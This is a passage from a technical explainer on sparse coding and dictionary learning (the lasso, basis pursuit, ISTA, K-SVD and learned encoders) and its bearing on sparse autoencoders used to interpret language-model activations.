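The L1 penalty produces zeros because the region it defines has corners. With three coefficients, the codes whose L1 norm is at most some number c fill an octahedron. At each of its corners only one coefficient is non-zero, and along each edge at most two are. As c increases from zero, the octahedron grows, and in the example it first touches the line of exact codes at the corner (0, 0, 2). Limiting the sum of squares instead gives a sphere, which has no corners. As it grows, it first touches the line at (0.6, 0.8, 1), where all three atoms are active. Tibshirani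 (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, used a similar picture for noisy data.

Corners alone don't guarantee a very sparse code. Minimising L1 over the exact codes is a linear program. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) note that for a signal of m numbers, the solution typically has exactly m non-zero coefficients. For a layer with 2,304 dimensions, that could mean 2,304 active atoms. The solution is much sparser only if the data point has a much sparser code and minimising L1 finds it.

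### From seismic traces to the lasso

Geophysicists study underground rock by sending a short pulse into the ground and recording the echoes. The recording is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of the pulse, one for each boundary between layers. The shifted pulses are the atoms, and the reflection strengths are the coefficients. The code is sparse because there are few boundaries.

Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, credit Claerbout and Muir (1973), in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, with first proposing L1 for seismic recordings. But the 1973 paper was mainly about fitting data that contain blunders, and it applied absolute values to the errors of the fit instead of the coefficients. For the measurements 2.17, 2.14 and 1638.03, the single value that minimises the sum of squared errors is the mean, 547.45, while the value that minimises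 the sum of absolute errors is the median, 2.17.

Claerbout and Muir also observed that the minimum usually lies at a corner. With M unknowns, the best fit typically satisfies M of the equations exactly, leaving zero error in each. They quoted Gauss, who had made the same observation in 1809 about a principle used by Laplace. Penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients, rather than the errors, makes some of the coefficients exactly zero.

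Later in the 1970s and in the 1980s, geophysicists recovered reflections by minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients, according to *Deconvolution of Point Sources* (Bernstein and Fernandez-Granda, 2017). This often gave exactly the right answer on noiseless data, even though the dictionary's atoms are hard to tell apart. A pulse and a slightly shifted copy of it are almost identical, so the dictionary's coherence is close to 1 and the guarantee based on coherence covers only one active atom.

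Bernstein and Fernandez-Granda proved that L1 minimisation still recovers the reflections exactly if they are far enough apart and there are at least two samples close to each. If reflections are closer together than roughly the width of the pulse, two different sets can produce nearly the same recording, and no algorithm could tell them apart once there is noise. Similar atoms in this dictionary are therefore harmful only when they are active together. For an SAE, it would be useful to measure the overlap between atoms active on the same token, as well as between all pairs of atoms in the dictionary.

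In the mid-1990s Tibshirani brought the penalty into statistics as the *lasso*, a method for predicting a response from many possible predictors. In sparse coding terms, the response is the data point, the predictors are the atoms, and the dictionary is known. The lasso minimises the squared error while keeping the L1 norm of the coefficients below a limit t. Lowering t has the same effect as raising λ.

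Statisticians already had two methods for this problem. Subset selection keeps only some of the predictors, which makes the model easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can change which ones it keeps. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is more stable but leaves every predictor in the model. Tibshirani wanted a method that was both interpretable and stable. He applied the lasso to data on men with prostate cancer, predicting the level of a blood marker from eight clinical measures. The lasso kept the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, the same three measures that subset selection chose.

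### Basis pursuit

In a paper first published in 1998, Chen, Donoho and Saunders used the name *basis pursuit* for finding the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. In one demonstration, they built a signal from two cosine waves whose frequencies were too close together for standard Fourier analysis to separate. The dictionary contained cosines at four times the usual number of frequencies, including the two in the signal.

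Matching pursuit began with a frequency between the two correct ones, because that single wave matched the signal best. It then added a series of alternating corrections, and nothing in the result showed that the signal consisted of two waves. Minimising the sum of squares spread the signal over many frequencies, while basis pursuit found the two correct ones.

Matching pursuit made the same mistake in the plane when it chose d₃ for x = d₁ + d₂, but minimising L1 also gave a wrong code there. Considering all the atoms at once avoids errors caused by a bad first choice, but it doesn't help when the wrong code has the smaller L1 norm.

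Basis pursuit also required a lot of computation. With one of their wavelet dictionaries, Chen and colleagues had to solve a linear program with 212,992 variables for a signal of 8,192 numbers. They could do so only because of then-recent advances in optimisation. For noisy signals, they gave up exact reconstruction and minimised a combination of squared error and the L1 norm, as the lasso does.

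### Soft thresholding and ISTA

With a single atom d of length 1, the minimum has a simple formula. Let c = d·x be the match between the atom and the data point. Expanding the squared error in

½‖x − zd‖² + λ|z|

gives ½z² − cz + λ|z| plus a constant. If z is positive, the slope is z − c + λ, which is zero at z = c − λ. This solution is valid only if c is larger than λ. By symmetry, the minimum is at c + λ if c is below −λ. If c lies between −λ and λ, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. The three cases combine into one function, called *soft thresholding*:

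S_λ(c) = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ, 0)

If the atoms are perpendicular to one another, their coefficients don't interact, so the formula applies to each one separately. Tibshirani noted that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed the same function for removing noise from wavelet coefficients.

If the atoms overlap, changing one coefficient changes the best value of the others, and the solution requires repeated steps. The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA), which Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol analysed in 2004, alternates between reducing the squared error and applying the threshold:

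z ← S_ηλ( z + η Dᵀ(x − Dz) )

The expression inside the brackets is a gradient step, which adds to each atom's coefficient η times the match between that atom and the current residual. Soft thresholding then moves each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than ηλ. The algorithm converges if η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. For the three atoms in the plane, L = 2.

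With x = (1.2, 1.6), λ = 0.3, η = 0.5 and a starting code of zeros, ISTA gives these codes:

| Round | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ | Coefficient of d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |

All three atoms are active after the first round, and it takes another 29 rounds to eliminate d₁ and d₂. A single round starting from zero, limited to non-negative coefficients, has the same form as an SAE's encoder. FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, speeds up ISTA by carrying part of each change into the next round. After n rounds, the gap between the loss and its minimum is at worst proportional to 1/n², compared with 1/n for ISTA.

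### Shrinkage and its remedies

The final code in the table has the right support, but its coefficient is 1.7, even though x = 2d₃. The formula for one atom also gives 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. At z = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. At z = 1.7 the error contributes 0.045 and the penalty 0.51, for a lower total of 0.555. When the reconstruction is nearly perfect, reducing z slightly adds almost no error but still lowers the penalty by 0.3 per unit of z.

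When the dictionary is orthogonal, the L1 penalty shrinks every active coefficient by the same amount, so small ones lose a larger share. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 2 loses 15% and one of 0.5 loses 60%. A smaller λ would reduce the loss but keep more of the small coefficients that come from noise. This shrinkage is a bias unless the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, in which case it is part of finding the most probable code.

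One remedy is to use L1 only to choose the support, then refit the chosen coefficients by least squares. Refitting restores the coefficient to 2 in the example, but it can't correct a wrong support. In Tibshirani's cancer data, subset selection chose the same three predictors as the lasso and fitted them by least squares, so the differences between the two sets of coefficients are due to shrinkage. The lasso shrank the coefficient of cancer volume from 0.65 to 0.56 and that of prostate weight from 0.25 to 0.10.

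Another remedy is a penalty that grows more slowly for large coefficients. Candès and colleagues proposed solving the L1 problem several times, weighting each coefficient's penalty by 1/(|z| + ε), where z is the coefficient's value in the previous solution. In the one-atom example with ε = 0.1, the first estimate of 1.7 gets a weight of 0.56, so the next threshold is 0.17 and the estimate rises to 1.83. A match of 0.4 first gives an estimate of 0.1, which gets a weight of 5, so the next threshold is 1.5 and the estimate becomes zero.

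Candès and colleagues tried this on a signal of 512 numbers, 130 of them non-zero, using 256 random measurements. Ordinary L1 minimisation missed 15 of the non-zero numbers and gave non-zero values to 141 that should have been zero. Two rounds of reweighting recovered the signal perfectly. The procedure in effect minimises the sum of log(|z| + ε), which is not convex, so it can settle on a solution that is not the best. Two of the three sparsity costs that Olshausen and Field tried in 1996 have the same drawback.

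Weights can also correct for atoms of unequal length. Candès and colleagues give an example with the atoms (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), in which the data point is exactly one unit of (1, 1). Minimising L1 returns a third of each of the other two atoms, which are longer. Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its atom gives the correct code a penalty of 1.41 and the wrong one 1.49, so minimising the weighted penalty returns the correct code.

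The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used this weighting instead of fixing the atoms' length. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the two approaches have the same optimal solutions, up to the scale of the atoms. The weighting can make training easier, but it does not remove the shrinkage.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

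A ReLU encoder can return a coefficient of 2, but it learns to return something closer to 1.7 because the smaller value gives a lower training loss. The loss for Claude 3 Sonnet has λ = 5 and no factor of ½, so by the formula for one atom, the penalty shortens each isolated contribution by 2.5.

In 2024 Wright and Sharkey called the effect in SAEs feature suppression. They measured it in an SAE for Pythia-70M and found that it depended mainly on how strongly a feature was active, as the formula predicts, and not on how often it was active. By modifying and fine-tuning the trained SAE, they reduced its squared error by 9%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse, and fine-tuning made the resulting increase in perplexity 24% smaller.

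Other researchers changed the encoder to prevent shrinkage. Their designs separate the selection of active atoms from the calculation of their coefficients. In the table, pⱼ is entry j of Wx + b, the encoder's value for atom j before any threshold.

| Encoder | Coefficient of atom j | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(pⱼ, 0) | L1 penalty on the coefficients |
| Gated | max(mⱼ, 0) if gⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | L1 penalty on the gate g |
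| JumpReLU | pⱼ if pⱼ > θⱼ, otherwise 0 | L0 penalty |
| TopK | max(pⱼ, 0) if pⱼ is among the k largest for this input, otherwise 0 | the number k |
| BatchTopK | max(pⱼ, 0) if pⱼ is among the nk largest in a batch of n inputs, otherwise 0 | the average number k |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the gated SAE in 2024. It computes two numbers for each atom, a gate gⱼ and a magnitude mⱼ, from nearly the same weights. The L1 penalty shrinks only the gate, which decides whether the atom is active but doesn't enter the final reconstruction. A second reconstruction term, computed from the gate values, keeps the gate informative. At similar reconstruction error, the gated SAE needed about half as many active features as an ordinary SAE.

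The same group then proposed JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold θⱼ for each atom and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 2 stays at 2, whereas soft thresholding would give 1.7. The L0 penalty is the same for every active coefficient, whatever its size, so shrinking a coefficient doesn't lower the penalty unless it reaches zero. The penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the researchers replaced it during training with an approximation that is non-zero near the threshold. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as well as gated and TopK SAEs.

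Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the L1 penalty with the TopK rule from the 2013 work on k-sparse autoencoders, and trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. They also tested for shrinkage by keeping the atoms an encoder had selected and refitting their coefficients. Refitting tended to raise the coefficients of ReLU SAEs but not those of TopK SAEs.

TopK uses the same number of atoms for every input, simple or complicated. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda removed this restriction with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that each input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity.

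We would expect removing shrinkage alone to improve reconstruction over a ReLU SAE, even if the atoms were no closer to the network's own features.

No single design had replaced the others by 2026. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* builds on the gated SAE and uses it as a baseline, while Dorrell tested his theory on ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small. In one set of experiments with gated SAEs on Pythia-1B, raising λ first reduced the number of active atoms to about 14 per token, but raising it further increased the number to about 20.

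### Non-negative and signed codes

All the encoders in the table return non-negative coefficients when their thresholds are non-negative, so an SAE may need both an atom and its negative where classical sparse coding needs one atom. Chen and colleagues also paired each atom in D with its negative to turn basis pursuit into a linear program, since this converts each signed code into a non-negative one with the same L1 norm.

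Dorrell discusses a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found such pairs in trained SAEs for Gemma 2. The paired atoms pointed in opposite directions and were active on 10 to 50% of the data points. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients.

To explain the pairs, Dorrell analysed data that vary along a single line. The SAE subtracts a constant b and then represents what is left with non-negative coefficients. When λ is small, the reconstruction is almost perfect. The best b is then the median, which minimises the sum of the absolute distances to the data, as in Claerbout and Muir's example.

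Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The median is 0 and the other values are positive, so one atom is enough. If the data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2, and the SAE needs one atom for the values above it and another for those below. Setting b to 0 would require only one atom but raise the total of the coefficients from 6 to 10. In general, the best solution uses one atom if more than half the data equal the lowest value, and two opposed atoms otherwise. Neither atom in a pair can be active more than half the time, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues found.

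An opposed pair of atoms may therefore represent a single quantity that the SAE has split at a point that depends on the median of the training data. Someone who labels the two atoms separately could mistake them for two features. The analysis assumes optimal codes and a single dimension, so some pairs in a language model may still be separate features.

Signed codes would make the pairs unnecessary. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds signs to the gated design. The coefficient is zero if the gate's value lies between two learned thresholds, one negative and one positive. Beyond either threshold, the coefficient has that threshold's sign, and the threshold is not subtracted from the coefficient's magnitude.

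If a fraction p of all features come in exactly opposed pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many atoms as a non-negative one. Each atom needs a few extra parameters, but for activations with 2,048 dimensions the signed SAE still has fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%. The experiments compared a signed SAE of 16,384 atoms with a non-negative gated SAE of 32,768 at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In three of the six cases, the signed SAE reconstructed the activations at least as well at every sparsity level they shared. In the other three, its fraction of variance explained was at most 0.025 lower. With 64 active atoms per token, its proportion of dead atoms was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

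The evidence that signed atoms are easier to interpret is weaker. Blinded judges could seldom name opposite meanings for an atom's positive and negative sides, and the same was true for the other methods tested. A signed SAE may therefore save space by putting two unrelated features on opposite sides of one atom, in which case a reader would still need a separate label for each sign. The results of interventions were more favourable. Changing one signed coefficient could push the model's behaviour in either direction, whereas a pair of seemingly opposite non-negative atoms did not have this effect.

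## K-SVD: learning the dictionary in alternating steps

Matching pursuit and basis pursuit find codes for a given dictionary. In *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad distinguish between building a dictionary from a mathematical model of the data and learning it from examples. Wavelets and curvelets come from the first approach. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, became one of the best-known examples of the second. In 2025, researchers applied a faster version to language model activations.

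### From designed to learned dictionaries

A designed dictionary is simple and often comes with a fast algorithm for computing codes. But Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) point out in *K-SVD* that its success depends on how well its atoms suit the signals. They expected learned dictionaries to do better, and thought the extra computation would matter less as computers improved.

In an earlier paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, the same researchers learned 441 atoms from 11,000 patches of face images, each 8 × 8 pixels. They then deleted half the pixels of a new face image and used the dictionary to fill them in. The root-mean-square error was 7.1 grey levels, compared with 18.4 for a designed dictionary of 441 Haar wavelets, which are simple step patterns. The learned dictionary also used slightly fewer atoms per patch, 4.8 instead of 5.4. The training patches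 also came from faces, so the test doesn't show that the dictionary would do as well on other images.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n data points, and Z the matrix whose columns are their codes. K-SVD looks for a dictionary D and codes Z that minimise

‖X − DZ‖², with at most k non-zero coefficients in each code and ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom

The limit k replaces the L1 penalty. Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

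1. Keep D fixed and find a code for every data point, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. Keep the supports fixed and change the atoms to reduce the error.

If the first step always found the best code, neither step could increase the error. Orthogonal matching pursuit can return a worse code than the one from the previous round, but the error never rises if the algorithm compares the two and keeps the better one. In experiments by Aharon and colleagues, K-SVD converged without this safeguard. As with other dictionary learning methods, the result may still not be the best dictionary.

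In the second half of each round, Olshausen and Field (1996) updated the dictionary with a small gradient step. Later methods differ mainly in what they replace that step with.

### Updating all the atoms at once

Engan, Aase and Husøy introduced the *method of optimal directions* (MOD) in 1999. Engan developed it in a thesis as a technique for designing frames, another name for overcomplete dictionaries. MOD keeps all the codes fixed and solves for the whole dictionary by least squares:

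D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹

MOD then rescales the atoms to length 1. Aharon and colleagues point out that repeating the 1996 gradient step indefinitely on the same codes would produce the same dictionary, which MOD finds in a single calculation.

MOD inverts a matrix with one row and one column per atom, which Aharon and colleagues considered nearly impractical for very large dictionaries. With 16,384 atoms, the matrix has about 268 million entries. MOD also leaves the coefficients unchanged, although they were chosen for the old atoms.

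### Updating one atom and its coefficients

K-SVD updates one atom at a time, together with its coefficients. To update atom dⱼ, it takes the data points whose codes use dⱼ, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and stores the remainders as the columns of a matrix E. It then finds the atom d and the row of coefficients c that minimise ‖E − dc‖².

The product dc is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the same vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best rank-one approximation of E. It decomposes E into a sum of rank-one matrices σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vectors have length 1 and the largest σ comes first. The new atom is u₁, and its new coefficients are the entries of σ₁v₁.

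A small example has three dimensions and two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1).

| Data point | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 3 | (0, 2, 0) |
| (0, 0.4, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0.4, 0) |

The total squared error is 1 + 4 + 0.16 = 5.16. The first two points use d₁. Subtracting 3d₂ from the second point gives E the columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The singular values of E are 3 and 1, and u₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) becomes the new d₁, with a coefficient of 2.12 for both points. Each column of E is now approximated by (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the squared error for these two points falls from 5 to 1. Changing d₁ while keeping its coefficients at 2 and 1 would have left an error of 1.8.

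K-SVD leaves the third point out of E because its code doesn't use d₁. If K-SVD included it, the SVD would give it a coefficient of 0.29 on d₁. Repeating this for every atom would fill the codes with small non-zero coefficients.

K-SVD then moves on to d₂, using the new d₁ and its new coefficients. Aharon and colleagues also tried updating every atom from the values at the start of the round, which would let many processors share the work. This version took more than four times as many rounds and gave a worse dictionary.

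A round of K-SVD can reduce the error less than a round of MOD. In the example, the total error is 0.58 after K-SVD has updated both atoms. MOD reaches 0.23 from the same starting point because it adjusts the two atoms jointly. The argument for K-SVD therefore depends on how the two methods perform over many rounds.

Repeating the atom updates without finding new codes would not work either. An update can change the coefficients in a data point's support but can't add an atom to it, so a data point assigned to the wrong atoms would keep them.

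### Updating from small batches

MOD and K-SVD go through the whole training set in every round. The online algorithm that Mairal and colleagues published in 2009 takes one data point or a small batch at a time. It computes L1 codes for the batch and adds them to two running sums:

A = Σ zzᵀ and B = Σ xzᵀ

These are the two matrices in MOD's formula, which is D = BA⁻¹ in this notation. Instead of inverting A, the online algorithm updates the atoms in turn:

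dⱼ ← dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B. If the new atom is longer than 1, the algorithm shortens it to length 1.

For patches of 100 pixels and 200 atoms, the two sums contain 60,000 numbers, however many patches the algorithm has processed. A training set of 100,000 such patches contains 10 million. However, the sums include outdated codes, computed with earlier versions of the dictionary. Mairal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the algorithm still converges to a stationary point of the objective, where the slope is zero.

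| Method | Atoms updated | Coefficients during the update | Data needed for each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | all at once | fixed | whole training set |
| K-SVD | one at a time | change with the atom | whole training set |
| Online | one at a time | fixed | one batch and two running sums |

SAE training uses small batches too, but it updates the encoder along with the dictionary.

### K-means as a special case

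K-means is a standard algorithm for sorting data points into K clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. In sparse coding terms, the centres are atoms of any length, and each code has a single non-zero coefficient, which must equal 1.

K-SVD follows the same pattern, and its name refers to the K singular value decompositions it performs in each round, one per atom. If each code has only one active atom, there are no other contributions to subtract, so E consists of the data points themselves. The atoms then don't affect one another's updates, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. If the coefficients must also equal 1, the best replacement for an atom is the mean of its data points, as in K-means.

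A sparse code can represent an image of a dog on a sofa with one atom for the dog and another for the sofa, whereas a clustering algorithm would have to put the image in a single cluster, perhaps with dogs or with sofas.

### Recovering a known dictionary

Aharon and colleagues tested whether K-SVD finds the right atoms by generating data from a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions. Each of the 1,500 data points combined three atoms, and in most of the tests they added noise. They ran K-SVD, MOD and a third algorithm for up to 80 rounds each. They counted an atom as recovered if its cosine with the closest learned atom, ignoring the sign, was above 0.99. Over 50 trials at each noise level, K-SVD recovered more atoms than the other two.

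The test in the earlier paper used 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 data points with seven active atoms each. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the atoms when the signal had at least 100 times the power of the noise. Kreutz-Delgado, Engan and colleagues had reported similar results with another algorithm, but it needed three to five times as many rounds.

K-SVD succeeded on these data with seven active atoms and an unknown dictionary, which is well outside the guarantee based on coherence. For 30 atoms in 20 dimensions, that guarantee covers at most four active atoms, even when the dictionary is known.

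As in the earlier tests on artificial data, the data satisfied the model's assumptions. The algorithm also had the correct number of atoms, and every atom was equally likely to occur, which researchers can't count on with language model activations.

### Removing noise from images

Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, used K-SVD to remove random noise from photographs. They learned 256 atoms for patches of 8 × 8 pixels, starting from a dictionary of cosine patterns. For each patch, orthogonal matching pursuit added atoms until the remaining error was about as large as the expected noise. After ten rounds of learning, the algorithm averaged the overlapping reconstructed patches, with a small contribution from the noisy image.

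The method works because noise has no pattern that recurs from patch to patch, so a few atoms can't reproduce it. As the noise increases, a patch needs fewer atoms to reach the error limit. The average fell from 2.96 atoms at one noise level to 1.12 at a higher one.

Elad and Aharon tested K-SVD on the same images and noise levels as a leading earlier study and averaged each result over five experiments. They reported that it matched and sometimes surpassed the best published methods. Learning the atoms from the noisy image itself worked better than learning them from clean photographs.

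That last result is useful for denoising, but it makes the atoms harder to interpret. If the best dictionary changes from one photograph to the next, its atoms describe a particular set of data and may not be basic parts of images in general. The dictionary an SAE learns may likewise depend on the text used to collect the activations.

### Atoms that no code uses

Learning can leave some atoms unused by any code. For such an atom, E has no columns, so K-SVD cannot update it. Similarly, in an SAE with a ReLU encoder, an atom whose coefficient is zero for every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training cannot directly revive it.

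Aharon and colleagues recommend replacing any atom that few codes use with the data point that the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1. They do the same with one of any two nearly identical atoms. They report that these replacements help the algorithm escape poor solutions, and justify them by assuming that all atoms are equally important.

That assumption is doubtful for language. Some concepts are far rarer than others, so a rarely used atom may correctly represent a rare concept. Replacing that atom would improve the average reconstruction but remove something the network represents. An atom that is never active over a very large sample is safer to replace.

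Bricken and colleagues used this stricter criterion in their 2023 work on SAEs. Four times during training, they identified atoms that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew a data point at random, with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on that point. They then pointed the atom towards the data point and reset the matching encoder weights. K-SVD always picks the worst-represented data point, whereas this procedure only makes badly represented points more likely to be picked.

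The close resemblance isn't evidence that Bricken and colleagues took the idea from K-SVD. K-means programs often restart an empty cluster from a badly fitted data point, so researchers could easily arrive at the same remedy independently. Bricken and colleagues did know about iterative dictionary learning, and a Stanford AI Lab article quotes their reasons for choosing an SAE instead.

### K-SVD on language model activations

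Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE because it can easily handle very large datasets, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", finding features in the activations that the network cannot access.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, addressed the first reason. By their estimate, the original algorithm would need more than 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B. Their version, Double-Batch K-SVD, took about eight minutes on a machine with 128 parallel workers. It differs from the original in four ways:

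- It finds codes by ordinary matching pursuit and computes the overlaps between atoms in advance. After choosing an atom, it can update all the matches by subtracting a multiple of one stored column.
- It updates atoms in groups, one per worker, and shares the results before starting the next group. This is a compromise between the original sequence and the fully parallel version that worked badly in 2006.
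- It computes only the first singular vector, from the matrix EEᵀ, whose size depends on the number of dimensions and not on the number of data points.
- It uses a new batch of 65,536 activations in each round, for 40 rounds.

Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms, with 20, 40 or 80 active atoms per code. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma and 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M. For Gemma, the smaller dictionary has less than twice as many atoms as the activations have dimensions, and the larger has about seven times as many.

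They compared the results with existing SAEs on six metrics from SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Autointerpretability | how well a short description predicts when an atom is active |
| Sparse probing | how well a few atoms predict a concept chosen in advance |
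| Absorption | how well the dictionary separates concepts that are distinct but often occur together |
| Spurious correlation removal | how far switching off a few atoms removes a misleading cue from a classifier |
| Attribute–value entanglement | how cleanly one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, can be changed without affecting the others |

With 4,096 atoms on Gemma, DB-KSVD scored higher than ReLU SAEs on every metric except autointerpretability and one of the sparse probing tests. It was also generally competitive with the newer SAEs, except on autointerpretability. The larger dictionary gave similar results, with better absorption scores than almost all the SAEs. The Pythia results were also similar, although no SAE scores were available for comparison on attribute–value entanglement.

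The smaller DB-KSVD dictionaries contained many nearly identical atoms, especially when each code had few active atoms. Valentin and colleagues suspected that these duplicates lowered the autointerpretability scores. They tried a *Matryoshka* version, which splits the dictionary into groups, fits the first group to the data, and fits each later group to what the previous groups leave unexplained. With 4,096 atoms, this produced fewer near-duplicates and better scores for autointerpretability and absorption, but slightly worse scores for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. SAEs with the same structure show similar trade-offs. With 16,384 atoms, the standard version already had few near-duplicates, and the Matryoshka version did not significantly improve autointerpretability.

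### What similar scores mean

Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, and suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limits on these metrics. The first claim has better support, because if gradient descent with a one-pass encoder were a poor way to learn dictionaries of this size, we would expect a very different algorithm to score clearly higher on most of the metrics, and it did not.

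The second is harder to establish, because nobody has calculated the highest possible scores. Both methods look for a dictionary that reconstructs activations with few active atoms. They could score alike because they share that objective, even if a different objective would produce atoms closer to the network's own features. Both also find codes approximately, so both could fall short of the best solution.

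Similar scores also do not mean that the two methods found the same atoms. Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries' scores and coherence, but matching individual atoms between the dictionaries would test this more directly.

In the experiments on images, which dictionary did better depended on the metric. Valentin and colleagues applied DB-KSVD and a TopK SAE to DINOv2-S, a vision model with 384-dimensional activations, and used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries. With 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained 87.5% of the variance, compared with 81.2% for the SAE, and scored 0.82 against 0.72 on autointerpretability. But when a classifier recognised each class of image from a single atom, its accuracy was 85.1% with DB-KSVD and 91.5% with the SAE.

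The atoms that gave the better reconstruction therefore didn't match the image classes better. This may be partly because about half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% of the SAE's. DB-KSVD's atoms may therefore combine unrelated features, as those of signed SAEs can.

The dictionaries may also have been trained on too little data. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of data points needed to identify a dictionary grows at least as fast as the square of the number of atoms. By that rule, 16,384 atoms need at least 16 times as much data as 4,096, but both dictionaries were trained on the same 2.6 million activations. The reconstruction error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations for both, but this shows only that more data had stopped improving the reconstruction.

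Bricken and colleagues' second concern is also unresolved. Apart from loss recovered, the metrics mostly test whether atoms correspond to concepts people recognise or can manipulate, not whether the network uses them.

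## Learned encoders: from LISTA to the amortisation gap

K-SVD and the other classical methods search for each data point's code separately. In the 2000s this made sparse coding too slow for recognising objects in photographs, because a recognition system needs a code for the patch around every position in an image. A grid of 128 × 128 positions requires solving 16,384 sparse inference problems per photograph. Researchers at New York University therefore trained networks to predict the codes. The simplest of these networks had almost the same form as the encoder in today's SAEs, and its weaknesses were known by 2010.

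### Predictive sparse decomposition

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained a dictionary and an encoder together. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition (PSD), minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − f(x)‖², with f(x) = G tanh(Wx + b)

The first two terms are the usual sparse coding objective. The third penalises the distance between the code z and the encoder's prediction f(x). The function tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and the diagonal matrix G rescales the result. For each patch, training starts z at the encoder's prediction, adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the whole loss, and then takes one gradient step on the dictionary and the encoder. After training, the encoder alone computes the code in a single pass.

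The number α sets how closely the codes must follow the encoder. At α = 0 the method is ordinary sparse coding with a separately trained encoder. As α goes to infinity, z must equal f(x), and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, like an SAE. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They report, without figures, that the autoencoder version gave good representations when the code was not much longer than the input, but that a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete dictionaries. SAEs for language models often have many times more atoms than dimensions, so this early comparison is evidence against them.

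On 20,000 image patches, with 64 atoms, the encoder approximated the codes of an exact L1 solver with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels, so the error had about half the variance of the exact codes. A separate encoder trained only to reproduce the exact codes reached 3.2 decibels. Joint training was therefore not the main source of error, and the encoder's simple form is a more likely one.

The encoder was more than 100 times faster than the exact solver, and its approximate codes gave recognition accuracy at least as high as the exact codes on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of objects. On handwritten digits, PSD had the worst reconstruction error of the four methods tested but the best classification accuracy. In a test on video, its codes changed less from one frame to the next than exact codes did.

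### Early sparse autoencoders and a test of their parts

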